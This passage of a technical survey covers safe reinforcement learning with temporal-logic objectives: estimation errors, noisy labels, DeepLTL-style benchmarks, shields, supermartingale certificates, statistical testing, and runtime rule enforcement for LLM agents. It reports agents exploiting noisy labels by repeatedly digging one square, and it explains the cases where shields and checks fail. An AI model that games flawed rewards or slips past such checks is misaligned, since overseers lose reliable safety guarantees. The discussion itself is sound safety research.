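| Patrol, then safety and charger equally | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Each of the three policies is exactly optimal for its own order. In a smaller grid, the robot risks entering danger whenever it patrols, so giving the patrol priority lowers the probability of permanent safety to 0.

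Small estimation errors can matter as much as the order of the objectives. Suppose patrolling ranks above safety and two policies both patrol with probability 1, but one is always safe and the other never is. If the learner overestimates the unsafe policy's patrol probability by 0.0001 relative to the other's, the two no longer tie, so the learner picks the unsafe policy without considering safety. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Lexicographic Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2021) warns of this effect because the random exit in its reward translation slightly overstates satisfaction probabilities.

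If safety is ranked first, the same error reduces safety by at most 0.0001, but the agent may fail the task entirely. A lexicographic order therefore protects safety from small errors only if safety comes first. Not every scheme allows this. Kazemi and colleagues rank a formula above an average reward, but it must be an absolute liveness formula, meaning that a run can still satisfy it whatever has happened so far. "G safe" doesn't qualify, because a run that has been unsafe even once can no longer satisfy it.

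In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) use a tolerance τ to restore the ties. The learner keeps every action whose estimated value for the first objective is within τ of the best, then chooses among these by the second objective. This finds the lexicographic optimum if τ is smaller than the smallest difference between the values of any two actions, but they note that a designer generally cannot know that difference in advance. For any other τ, they prove that the eventual loss on the first objective is at most τ/(1 − γ).

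If safety is the first objective and its discounted value ranges from 0 to 1, that bound is weak. At γ = 0.99 and τ = 0.01, the agent may give up 0.01 at every step, so the bound equals 1 and allows a total loss of safety. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.01, τ must be at most 0.0001. The method still has an advantage over a constraint because the designer doesn't need to know what level of safety is achievable.

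Hahn and colleagues instead turn the ranking of objectives into a weighted sum. Let g be the smallest nonzero difference between the probabilities that two deterministic memoryless policies satisfy the same objective. The sum preserves the ranking if each weight is at least 1 + 1/g times the next one and the estimation error, multiplied by the sum of the weights, is below g. With three objectives and g = 0.01, the weights are 10,201, 101 and 1, and the error must be below about one in a million.

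In the experiments, the weights grew by a factor of 10 or 20 per rank, and the learner found the right policies. A factor of 10 meets the condition only if g is at least 1/9. The outcomes in the robot grid differ by at least 0.25, so the experiments show that the method works when outcomes are far apart, which is when errors are least likely to matter.

### Requiring safety with probability 1

A designer may demand that the agent stay safe with probability 1. There is no slack in this requirement, but the learner can check it without estimating any probabilities. As Palasamudram and colleagues note, the transition graph alone determines from which states some policy satisfies an omega-regular specification with probability 1. For "G safe", the calculation is short:

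1. Start with all the safe states.
2. Remove every action that can lead outside the remaining states.
3. Remove every state that has no actions left.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

An agent that starts in a remaining state and uses only the remaining actions stays safe forever, however badly it performs the task, so its safety no longer depends on ε. In the opening example, this restriction rules out the reckless policy, which needs a removed action, but still allows the cautious one.

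Errors in the learner's probability estimates do no harm here. If an action causes a crash with probability 0.2 and the learner estimates 0.001, it still removes the action. It would also remove an action that crashes once in a billion uses. If every action in an environment carries some such risk, the learner removes them all, and the designer has to accept a q below 1.

If the learner adds a transition to the graph that does not exist, it may remove a harmless action and make the task harder. If it misses a real one, it may keep a dangerous action and still report a safety probability of 1, as with the robot whose waiting position slipped once in 100,000 steps.

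If a lower bound on the transition probabilities is known, learning the graph can take relatively few samples. For example, with 10 states, two actions and a probability of at least 0.001 for every possible transition, about 8,300 samples of each state-action pair reveal all the transitions with probability at least 95%.

Without such a bound, trials without a slip support a guarantee only over a limited time. If an action has had n independent trials without a slip, the chance of a slip within T further uses is below about 3T/n, with 95% confidence. Showing at that confidence that the chance is under 1% over 10,000 uses takes about 3 million trials without a slip.

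## What happens when a neural network stands in for exact values

The calculations so far keep a separate entry for every state and action, but most realistic tasks have too many states for that. LetterWorld, a small test environment for temporal-logic tasks, is a seven-by-seven grid in which 12 letters each appear twice at random positions. The letters can be arranged in about 10³⁴ ways, so an agent almost never sees the same arrangement twice. Learners for such tasks use a neural network, which computes values or action probabilities from what the agent observes and applies what it learned in one state to similar ones. This makes learning possible, but the network's output is slightly wrong almost everywhere, and there are no visit counts to show how wrong it is in a particular state.

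### How small errors in value add up

Let Q(s, a) be the network's estimate of the best achievable value after action a in state s. Suppose every estimate is within ε of the truth, and the agent always takes the action with the highest estimate. Its value is then at most

2ε / (1 − γ)

below the optimum in every state. Satinder Singh and Richard Yee proved this in 1994, and *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (2019) uses it as a standard lemma. At any one step, the network may rate the chosen action ε too high and the best action ε too low, so the choice costs at most 2ε. The agent can make such a mistake at every step, and the discounted sum of these losses is 2ε/(1 − γ).

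For values between 0 and 1, such as those that approximate a satisfaction probability, the bound soon becomes useless:

| Discount factor γ | Largest loss if ε = 0.001 | ε needed for a loss of at most 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 0.00005 |
| 0.999 | 2 | 0.000005 |
| 0.9999 | 20 | 0.0000005 |
| 0.99999 | 200 | 0.00000005 |

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives a nearly identical bound for state values and calls it "pessimistic but finite". When the value is a probability, a bound of 1 or more is uninformative because it holds for every policy. Temporal specifications push learners towards the lower rows, because rewards match satisfaction only as the discount factor approaches 1. Bozkurt and colleagues used 0.99999, which requires accuracy of about the spacing between neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers just below 1.

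The bound describes the worst case, but even a small error can make an agent fail completely. Suppose γ is 0.9999 and an agent next to its goal can either enter or wait. Entering is worth 1, and waiting one step before entering is worth 0.9999. If the network overestimates the value of waiting by 0.001, the agent waits. The estimates are the same at every step, so it never enters and satisfies "F goal" with probability 0. At γ = 0.99, waiting is worth 0.99, and the same error raises the estimate only to 0.991, so the agent still enters.

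Errors in the network's value estimates don't change the agent's choice if they are smaller than half the gap between the values of the best action and the next best. When one action carries a 10% risk of permanent failure, the gap is about 0.1 even at γ = 0.9999, and a decent network chooses correctly. The gap is tiny when an action only causes delay, or when it causes permanent failure once in 10,000 uses. Choosing wrongly in these cases can still make the agent fail the whole task, because it may take such an action at every step.

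The bound gets worse when it also accounts for how the learner obtains its estimates. For a learner that repeatedly fits a linear estimate of its current policy's values and then improves the policy, the 2019 paper's bound is about 6δ/(1 − γ)², where δ is the fitting error in each round. With δ = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the bound is about 60. Both bounds also assume a limit on the error in every state, whereas training reduces the average error over the states the agent visits.

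### Dead ends that keep a false value

Q-learning tries to solve the Bellman equations, which can have several solutions when a reward scheme leaves unrewarded steps undiscounted, as eventual discounting does. *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* (Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a three-state example. From the first state, one action leads to an accepting state and the other to a dead end, and the agent stays forever in whichever it reaches.

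In the accepting state, the equation is V = 1 − γ_B + γ_B·V, whose only solution is 1. In the dead end, it is V = V, which holds for any number. The true value there is 0, but a learner that settled on 2 would go to the dead end. Capping all values at 1 does not fully solve the problem, because the learner could still settle on 1 there and be indifferent between the two actions.

Xuan and colleagues prove that the solution is unique and correct if the learner assigns the value 0 to every state in a rejecting component, which is a set of states that a run can never leave and that contains no accepting state. *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward* (2024) relies on this condition holding at every iteration. A table that starts at zero meets it automatically. A neural network isn't guaranteed to, because the same weights determine the values of many states, and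 an update that raises the value of an accepting state can also raise that of a similar-looking state in a rejecting component. Forcing that value back to 0 requires knowing which states are in rejecting components, and a learner in an unknown environment doesn't know this.

A discount factor just below 1 makes the solution unique again, but false values shrink slowly. At γ = 0.99999, the equation in the dead end is V = 0.99999·V. Each exact update lowers a false value by 0.001%, so halving it takes about 69,000 updates. If the network's fitting error also adds 0.00001 at each update, the equation becomes V = 0.99999·V + 0.00001, and its solution is 1, the same value as certain success.

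### Policies that never rule out an action

Many deep-learning methods train a policy directly instead of choosing the action with the highest value. The network scores each action, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that are always positive. For continuous actions such as steering, the network usually outputs the mean and spread of a normal distribution, which gives some probability to every command. Training often adds a bonus for randomness so that the agent keeps exploring.

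An agent that is always one wrong action away from an unsafe state, and takes that action with probability 0.0001 per step, is no safer than the leaking action in the discounted-safety example. It violates "G safe" within 10,000 steps about 63% of the time, but this barely lowers its discounted reward. To keep the risk of a violation below 1% over a ten-hour shift at ten decisions per second, the probability of a wrong action must be below about 3 in 100 million per step. With two actions, the safe one then needs a score about 17 points higher than the unsafe one in every state where the agent could make this mistake.

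How much approximation errors matter depends on the class of specification. In a finite environment without traps, an agent that must keep returning to a loading bay can go on making random wrong turns and still return infinitely often. But a single slip violates "G safe" (always stay safe). Random errors also violate persistence tasks such as "F G up" (eventually keep the pendulum up forever) if the chance of a fall stays above some fixed positive level, because the pendulum then falls infinitely often, even if the agent swings it up again every time.

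An engineer can remove this noise by always taking the most probable action after training. But this policy differs from the one the learner trained and evaluated. It may alternate forever between two states that the random policy would eventually have left, and it still makes every mistake to which the network assigns the highest probability.

### Satisfying the formula on the wrong labels

The automaton reads only labels such as "goal" and "unsafe". In a simulator these labels are exact, but a robot has to infer them from cameras and other sensors, often with a second neural network. According to *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024), the vast majority of deep-learning work with LTL or reward machines ignores errors in the inferred labels.

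Suppose a policy satisfies the formula on the inferred labels with probability v, and at least one label in the run is wrong with probability w. Then the policy satisfies the formula on the true labels with probability at least v − w. With an error rate of one in 10,000 per step, w is about 0.1 over 1,000 steps and 0.63 over 10,000. Over an infinite run, w is 1, so the lower bound is at most zero and guarantees nothing.

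Better optimization does not correct a detector's errors and can make their effects worse. Suppose a detector wrongly reports "goal" once in 1,000 steps, wherever the agent is. An agent that stands still then satisfies "F goal" on the labels with probability 1. If reaching the real goal involves any risk, standing still is the better policy according to the labels. For "G safe", a detector that gives false alarms at this rate eventually reports a violation under every policy, so every policy has probability 0 of satisfying the formula on the labels and all are equally optimal.

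Agents do exploit such errors. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL*, a 2022 study of reward machines, tested agents on a grid where they dig for gold and a noisy model estimates which squares contain it. When the labels were perfect, all the methods did nearly as well as possible. With noisy labels, a method that treated successive digs as independent usually learned to dig in the same square repeatedly. If each dig counts as a new 30% chance of gold, ten digs seem 97% certain to find some, even though digging again doesn't change whether the square contains gold. Another method treated a label as true whenever its estimated probability passed a threshold, and it failed when an error pushed the estimate across that threshold. Tracking how labels depend on each other over time made the agent much more robust.

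Parac (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, learns the reward machine itself from noisy labels by searching for a machine that fits the histories with the least uncertainty. The resulting agents performed about as well as agents with handcrafted machines. This is evidence of good average reward, but it does not bound how often the agent satisfies a task according to the true labels.

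### What finite-sample theory covers

Finite-sample guarantees exist even for learners that can't keep a table of values. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025) studies agnostic policy learning, in which the user fixes a class of policies, such as all those that a certain network can represent, and the learner must find a policy within ε of the best one in the class. The class need not contain an optimal policy. If the best network in the class satisfies a formula with probability 0.6 and ε is 0.01, a learner that reaches 0.59 has succeeded.

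Li shows that with a generative model, the number of samples needed in the worst case depends on the policy class's spanning capacity. This is roughly the largest number of state-action pairs that policies in the class can reach at a single step of any deterministic environment. For the class of all policies with two actions and a horizon of 50 steps, it is about 10¹⁵. Without a generative model, even a small spanning capacity is not enough to keep the number of samples small, and the class needs further structure.

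Learners of this kind can need a lot of data even in an easy environment. Li measures how easy an environment is by its coverability, which is good when a single distribution over states can cover everything that the policies in the class visit. Li constructs a case with good coverability in which every such learner needs a number of samples exponential in the horizon. Methods that learn values can exploit coverability, but only by assuming that their function class can represent the right values.

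The same trade-off appears with linear values. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* reports a bound of d³H⁴/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors, when rewards and transitions are linear in d known features. With 100 features and a horizon of 1,000 steps, the formula gives about 10¹⁶ episodes to get within 1% of the largest possible total reward. The survey warns that applying such bounds to an arbitrary deep network's features can give misleading confidence, because the network may violate the linearity assumption. It suggests fitting values to data from random behaviour and checking whether errors on fresh data grow with the horizon.

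These results all concern rewards. They carry over to finitary formulas, which reduce to fixed-horizon rewards, but not to "F goal" or "G safe" without a deadline. In the three-state example behind the impossibility theorem, a learner needs an unlimited number of samples even when it chooses between only two policies, "always a₁" and "always a₂". Restricting the learner to a small class of networks therefore does not avoid the theorem.

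### Deep-learning results on temporal-logic tasks

Experimental results are much more encouraging. *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) trains one network to carry out many formulas, including ones it has never encountered. A program translates each formula into an automaton and lists the paths to its accepting cycles. Each path becomes a sequence of things to reach and things to avoid, which the network receives as input. During training, the agent gets random sequences like these, with a reward of 1 for completing one and −1 for touching something it should avoid.

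The agents trained for 15 million steps per environment and were then tested on 16 complex finite-horizon formulas, with five separately trained networks and 500 episodes for each. Average success ranged from 86% to 100%. It was at least 97% in LetterWorld and at least 90% in ZoneEnv, where a simulated robot drives between coloured regions. The agents succeeded 98% of the time on a formula that needed an automaton with 656 states, but only 82% of the time on a much simpler formula with five letters to avoid.

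These measurements come from finite episodes. The paper's theorem covers a policy that is exactly optimal under eventual discounting, but the experiments discount every step, with factors between 0.94 and 0.998. Jackermeier and Abate chose this because they also want the agent to finish quickly, and they say that solutions to the resulting problem are "not guaranteed to be probability-optimal". At a factor of 0.94, a reward 75 steps away is worth about 1% of an immediate one.

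The results for infinite-horizon tasks measure how far the agent got instead of whether it succeeded. On "F G blue", for example, the agent stayed in the blue region for an average of 563 steps after committing to stay, compared with 266 for GCRL-LTL, an earlier method. That is a clear improvement, but an agent that leaves the region after 563 steps has not done what it committed to.

Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025), in *One Subgoal at a Time*, introduced a successor called GenZ-LTL, which pursues one subgoal at a time and treats whatever the agent must avoid as a hard constraint instead of a penalty. A second value function estimates the worst future violation, and training maximizes progress while trying to keep this estimate at or below zero. However, the practical algorithm enforces the constraint only on average over sampled states, using learned values, so the learned policy can still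 violate it.

Largely the same team then compared several methods, its own included, on a common benchmark. Guo, İşik and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRLBench*, used five trained networks per method and 100 runs for each. On finite tasks in the Zone environment, DeepLTL's success fell from 0.84 on formulas like those in training to 0.71 on more complex ones, while GenZ-LTL's fell only from 0.98 to 0.96. The infinite-horizon tasks, which all included a safety requirement, separated the methods further. The table gives the fraction of runs that violated it:

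| Task | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter grid, recurrence | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Zone, recurrence | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| Zone, persistence | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Robot arm, recurrence | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Modelling safety separately clearly helps, but a violation rate is hard to interpret without the length of the run, which is unclear here. The stated maximum for Zone is 1,000 steps, yet GenZ-LTL's persistence runs averaged about 8,000 visits to accepting states, so they must have been longer. If the recurrence runs lasted 10,000 steps and violations occurred at a constant rate, a rate of 0.04 per run would mean a 77% chance of a violation during a ten-hour shift at ten decisions per second.

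The agent in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hau and Abate, 2026) instead keeps a probability distribution over possible models of the environment and updates it after every step. It chooses actions by simulating possible futures and tracking the automaton's state in each. In small grids the distribution comes from transition counts, and in continuous environments it covers a set of neural networks that each predict what happens next.

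On a slippery ten-by-ten grid, the agent satisfied three finite-horizon formulas in 99.3% to 99.8% of tests, compared with 96.8% to 99.5% for a version of LCRL, which learns no model. On a task with two successive goals and a region to avoid, the agent needed 75 training episodes instead of 125. In cart-pole, a finitary task lasting 200 steps, or four simulated seconds, both methods kept the pole up and avoided the unsafe zones throughout every test.

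The paper proves no finite-sample guarantee. An ideal Bayesian agent does best on average over the models it considers possible, so a hazard it considers very unlikely has little influence on its choices. If none of the networks in its set predicts a hazard, the agent can't plan for it. The agent was also far from safe during training, committing about 21.5 violations in 40 episodes on the grid task with a region to avoid. A cautious version, which switched to its second choice when the model predicted too high a risk at the next step, committed 18.7.

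### Average success and worst-case assurance

A success rate is an average over test episodes, so it doesn't show a user who needs assurance where or how badly a network fails. Even if the network succeeds in all 500 test episodes, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, at 95% confidence.

The success rate is also an average over layouts, so 98% may mean a 2% risk of failure in every layout or certain failure in one layout out of 50. Jackermeier and Abate tested DeepLTL on a ZoneEnv layout designed so that one of two possible targets was much riskier to reach than the other. It succeeded in 79.6% of episodes, well below its results on random layouts but far above GCRL-LTL's 9.2%. Nobody has shown that this is the worst layout. Manganaris and colleagues list poor performance in unfamiliar settings and vulnerability to adversarial inputs among the known weaknesses of neural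 robot policies, and random testing is unlikely to reveal either.

Published figures average over several trained networks, but a user deploys only one. DeepLTL's violation rate of 0.34 on the Zone recurrence tasks had a standard deviation of 0.13 between training runs, so two networks trained the same way can differ considerably in safety. Testing the chosen network separately solves this problem, but the result holds only for runs of the tested length in environments like those tested.

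## The case for enforcing or checking safety outside the learner

A network that fails in one layout out of 50 is dangerous only if its actions go unchecked. Some researchers therefore train the learner for performance and enforce or check safety separately. They put a shield between the agent and its environment to block dangerous actions, try to prove mathematically that the trained policy is safe, or run the policy many times and count the violations. On this view, how close the policy is to optimal affects how well it performs the task, but not whether it is safe.

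### How a shield works

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, explain the method with a hot-water tank. An agent opens and closes the inflow valve and learns to save energy. The tank must never run dry or reach 100 litres, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. Up to 1 litre flows out per second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. The designer builds the shield in three steps:

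1. Translate the safety specification into an automaton that moves to an error state when a run violates it.
2. Describe the environment with a second automaton, the abstract model. It lists what may happen after each action, without probabilities, and must include everything that can really happen.
3. Combine the two into a game in which the environment may pick any outcome the model allows. Then repeatedly remove dangerous actions and states, as in the calculation for safety with probability 1, and permit the actions that remain.

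The game for the tank has 602 states, and a program built the shield in less than a second. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because at 94, three seconds of inflow with no outflow could add 6 litres and bring the tank to 100. When the level is low, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because closing it at 3 could empty the tank before the valve may open again.

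If the real environment does only what the model allows, every policy that acts through the shield satisfies the specification. That includes an untrained network that picks actions at random, so the guarantee also covers training. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if some environment consistent with the model could then produce a violation whatever the agent did next.

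The shield can give the agent a list of permitted actions, or it can replace a forbidden action after the agent has chosen it. A shield that replaces actions has to stay in place after training, because the agent may never learn to avoid a forbidden action if choosing it has always led to a safe result.

In one experiment, a simulated car learned to drive around a block. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training. In the video game Seaquest, the shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out. The submarine was controlled by a deep-learning agent whose only input was the screen. The agent's score was about the same with and without the shield.

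A shield of this kind can't enforce "F goal", because an agent that waits forever violates that formula without taking any action the shield could block.

### Shields that allow some risk

In many environments every useful action carries a small risk, so a classical shield blocks nearly all of them. The designer may prefer to set a limit, for example that at most 20% of runs become unsafe. Early probabilistic shields blocked an action if the ratio of its risk to that of the safest available action was too high. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that this rule does not guarantee any such limit.

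The example has three stages. The last carries an unavoidable 10% risk of a crash, and at each of the first two the agent can take or avoid another 10% risk. One risky choice brings the total to 19%, which is within the limit of 20%, but two bring it to 27.1%. The shield judges each choice separately, and since each raises the lowest achievable risk from 10% to 19%, it allows both or neither.

A shield with memory of past events can solve this example, but memory isn't always enough. Suppose a coin toss sends a robot left or right, and on either side it can stop safely or drive into a wall. The probability of a crash must not exceed 50%. A policy that crashes on only one side meets this limit, but a policy that crashes on both does not. When the robot is about to crash on the left, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done on the right. It must risk either blocking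 a policy that meets the limit or allowing one that doesn't. Heck and colleagues use the coin-toss example to prove that, for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, some environment has no shield that both guarantees the limit and never interferes with a policy that meets it.

They settle for shields that guarantee the limit and allow as much as they can. Their offline method starts with a shield that permits only the safest actions, then goes through a log of the agent's choices. It permits each choice only if the worst policy the shield would then allow still meets the limit. For an agent that ignores safety, each entry in the table gives the probability of an unsafe run, followed by the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed.

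| Task and limit | No shield | Classical shield | Action-by-action shield | Offline shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management, 0.05 | 0.48 | 0 (77%) | 0.48 (almost all) | 0.05 (85%) |
| Small drone task, 0.2 | 0.24 | 0 (21%) | 0.24 (almost all) | 0.20 (66%) |
| Large drone task, 0.2 | 0.91 | 0 (16%) | 0.14 (92%) | 0.20 (74%) |

In the first two tasks, the action-by-action shield did almost nothing. In the third, it met the limit and was more permissive than the offline shield, but no theorem guarantees that result.

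Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, had already avoided this difficulty by requiring more information from the agent. The agent starts with a risk budget equal to the limit, and with every action it states the budget it will have in each possible next state. The average of these budgets, weighted by the transition probabilities, can't exceed the current budget, and no budget can be lower than the smallest risk achievable from that state. In the coin-toss example, the agent can assign a budget of 1 to the left and 0 to the right, or the reverse, but not 1 to both. The theorem of Heck and colleagues doesn't apply because the agent has committed to a budget even for the branch it never reaches.

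Every policy that keeps to its budgets meets the limit. If the shield's values for the smallest achievable risks are exact, the best of these policies earns as much reward as any policy that meets the limit. In all the test environments, the shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training. It learned much more slowly than an unshielded agent when it had to cross a bridge over lava, where the direct route was the dangerous one.

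### Building a shield from data

These probabilistic shields need the transition probabilities that matter for safety, which a learner usually doesn't have. A designer could estimate them from samples. But in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) found that shields built on plain estimates often missed the required safety level when there were few samples. Their method instead computes a confidence interval for each probability and assumes the worst values within the intervals. With high confidence, every policy the shield allows then meets the required safety level in the true environment.

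The drawback is that the method must be cautious when samples are few. Suppose a crash is possible but hasn't occurred in 1,000 samples, and the designer accepts an error probability of 0.001 for the interval. The interval still allows a crash probability of 0.76% per step, or a 53% risk over 100 steps. To show that the risk over 100 steps is below 5%, the designer needs about 15,000 samples without a crash. In one of the Pacman environments, the intervals were at first so wide that no shield could meet the limit. With up to 20,000 samples per state-action pair, rewards came close to those of a shield that knew the true probabilities. The reported safety rates come from only 15 test episodes per training run, so the case for the method rests mainly on its theorem.

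Like the earlier guarantees for learners, that theorem requires either the transition graph or a lower bound on p_min.

Other recent shields give up part of the guarantee instead. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the probabilities while the agent explores and recompute the shield as the estimates change. They point out that the designer must then balance exploration against safety, since the agent may have to try a dangerous action to learn that it is dangerous. *ProSh* (2025) uses no model, but its guarantee depends on the accuracy of a learned value function, and its theory focuses on deterministic environments. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, train a similar function to predict whether a whole manoeuvre will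 end safely. In simulated city navigation, training was considerably safer than with a shield that looks one step ahead, and task performance was as good. As with *ProSh*, though, safety depends on how accurate the learned function is.

### A proof for a finished policy

A designer who already has a trained network can try to prove that it is safe. The proof takes the form of a certificate, a function V that assigns a number of at least 0 to every state. To show that the policy reaches its target without entering an unsafe state with probability at least ρ, V must meet three conditions:

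- It is at most 1 in every initial state.
- It is at least 1/(1 − ρ) in every unsafe state.
- Until the run reaches the target or a state with a value that high, V falls on average by at least some fixed amount per step.

The values of V along a run form a supermartingale, which behaves like the money of a gambler who loses on average. A gambler who starts with at most 1 has at most a 1% chance of ever holding 100, so for ρ = 0.99 the run becomes unsafe with probability at most 1%. Because V can't fall forever without going below 0, all other runs reach the target. The conditions depend only on what this policy does, so it doesn't matter how the agent learned it or how far from optimal it is.

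*Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) represents V by a second neural network. A learner produces a candidate V, and a verifier divides the state space into small cells and checks the conditions at one point in each. To cover the rest of the cell, the verifier requires the conditions to hold at that point with an extra margin, which depends on how steeply V and the policy can change. If the check fails, the learner receives the states where it failed and adjusts V and, if necessary, the policy before the next check.

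High levels of safety make V very steep. For ρ = 0.999999, V has to rise from 1 to a million between the initial and the unsafe states, so the verifier needs extremely small cells. Badings and colleagues train the network to output the logarithm of V instead, which has to rise only from 0 to about 13.8. With this change and better estimates of steepness, they verified policies at probabilities as high as 99.9999%.

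An error in the certificate network does less harm than an error in a policy network. If V is wrong, the verifier rejects it and the designer loses time, but no unsafe policy passes. But the verifier needs the equations of motion and the noise distribution, so its proof covers only the system they describe. If the system later changes, the proof may no longer hold. *VeRecycle* (2025) studies how much of the old guarantee a designer can then recover.

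The main practical limit is the number of variables. With 100 cells per variable, a pendulum described by its angle and speed needs 10,000 cells, and a system with five variables needs 10 billion. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) certifies a neural network that swings a pendulum into a target region and keeps it there. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) certifies random processes with three to five variables, for which an earlier method found no valid certificate. It also trains controllers together with their certificates, at a required success probability of 0.95. A policy that only just met that standard would almost certainly fail at least once in 100 runs. All of these systems have far fewer variables than a robot that steers by camera images.

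Reinforcement learning may help designers find certificates. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with a suitable reward and under some conditions, the value function of a policy that satisfies its specification with probability 1 contains a certificate. The agent's expected reward rises as it approaches the rewarded states, so subtracting the value from its maximum gives a function that falls. The designer can then evaluate the policy and check the result instead of searching for V directly. This works for any omega-regular specification, but so far only experiments on small grids support it.

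The margin for error can also be tiny. In the proof, V falls by at least (1 − γ)γ^(H−1) per step, where H bounds the expected time to the next reward. For γ = 0.99 and H = 1,000, that is about 0.0000004 on a scale from 0 to 100. Neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers near 100 are further apart than this, so a slightly inaccurate network could easily fail the check even if the policy is safe.

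### Testing the finished policy

Statistical testing is simpler and needs no equations. The designer fixes the policy, runs it n times and counts the violations. If the true violation rate is r, the probability that all n runs are free of violations is (1 − r)ⁿ. At r = 3/n this is about 5%, so if no run has a violation, the designer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. One violation raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

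To show that fewer than one run in a million is unsafe, the designer needs about 3 million runs with no unsafe ones. If each run is a ten-hour shift, that is about 3,400 years of operation, or more than three years for a fleet of 1,000 robots. A simulator is much faster but omits whatever its programmers did not foresee.

The test must also use new runs. If a designer tests 20 unsafe policies and each has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes.

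Checking a policy takes far less data than learning one. Perez and colleagues show that about ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) runs are enough to estimate a fixed policy's satisfaction probability to within 2ε, even for a task that never ends. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is about 18,400 runs, however many states the environment has. But each run has to last for the recurrence time to show where the policy will end up, so the tester has to know that time or a bound such as p_min.

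Without such knowledge, no number of finite runs supports a claim about unbounded time, a point that Daca and colleagues made in 2017.

### How much of the learning problem comes back

With shields and certificates, the safety argument no longer depends on the policy being correct, but it does depend on the model of the environment being correct. Suppose a pipe bursts and the water tank loses 3 litres per second, when the model allows at most 1. The tank can now run dry whatever the shield does. The construction of Alshiekh and colleagues also treats the game as won once the environment has broken the model's rules, so the shield then permits every action. The original guarantee no longer holds, though a designer could use the detected violation to trigger an alarm or a shutdown.

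All three approaches also need correct labels. In Seaquest, the shield read the oxygen level directly from the simulator. A shield that uses a camera to detect nearby walls will permit a crash when the camera is wrong, and a tester who uses the same camera may not count the crash.

Alshiekh and colleagues concede that the need for a model is the main downside of their method, but argue that it is unavoidable because without one nobody could know which actions to permit. The impossibility theorems support this argument. Still, there are two good reasons to think that the model a shield needs is often easier to get than the one a learner would need.

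The state space a shield needs can be much smaller than that of the full task. In the Pacman experiment of Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, the agent collected coins and avoided a ghost. The shield could ignore the coins, which left just over 100,000 states. Tracking even 100 coins would have multiplied that number by about 10³⁰.

The model can also include transitions that the real system never makes, since these only make a classical shield more cautious. If the tank's outflow never exceeds 0.5 litres per second, a shield whose model allows 1 litre per second still keeps the tank safe. An engineer can often justify such an upper limit from the width of a pipe, without collecting samples.

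However, if the model is too cautious, no shield exists. If it allowed an inflow of up to 40 litres per second, opening the valve for three seconds could overfill even an empty tank, while keeping it closed could eventually let the tank run dry. The method suits tanks, valves and gridworlds because an engineer can list and bound their dangers. On a busy road, a model that allowed everything other drivers might do would probably leave a car with few permitted actions other than staying parked.

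### Guaranteed safe AI and rules for language-model agents

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this approach to AI systems in general. Each system would come with a model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects and a verifier that produces a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of harm, relative to that model. Shields and certificates need the same components on a much smaller scale.

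Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs are about symbols, and that we are unlikely to have models of the physical world any time soon that are accurate enough for strong guarantees against the most serious threats. The results on shields and certificates strongly support this objection. Modeling how people, markets or diseases respond to an AI system's actions is far harder than modeling a five-variable system, and a conservative model might forbid almost every action. The proposal is more convincing for narrow systems with well-understood physics, such as a power plant controller.

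Rules for language-model agents, which carry out tasks by calling software tools, avoid part of this problem. For example, the rule "Verify the customer's identity before opening the account" concerns only the order of the agent's own actions. A program can enforce it without a model of the customer or the world by blocking the call that opens the account until the call that verifies identity has succeeded.

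*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes Agent-C, a system that checks each tool call against temporal constraints as the language model writes it, and makes the model produce a permitted call instead of a forbidden one. In simulated retail and airline customer service, compliance rose from about 77% to 100% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from about 84% to 100% with GPT-5. The agents also completed slightly more tasks.

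A program that blocks every forbidden call should produce full compliance, but that compliance covers only what the rules and their labels capture. If an impostor passes the identity check, the agent opens the account and the log shows no violation.
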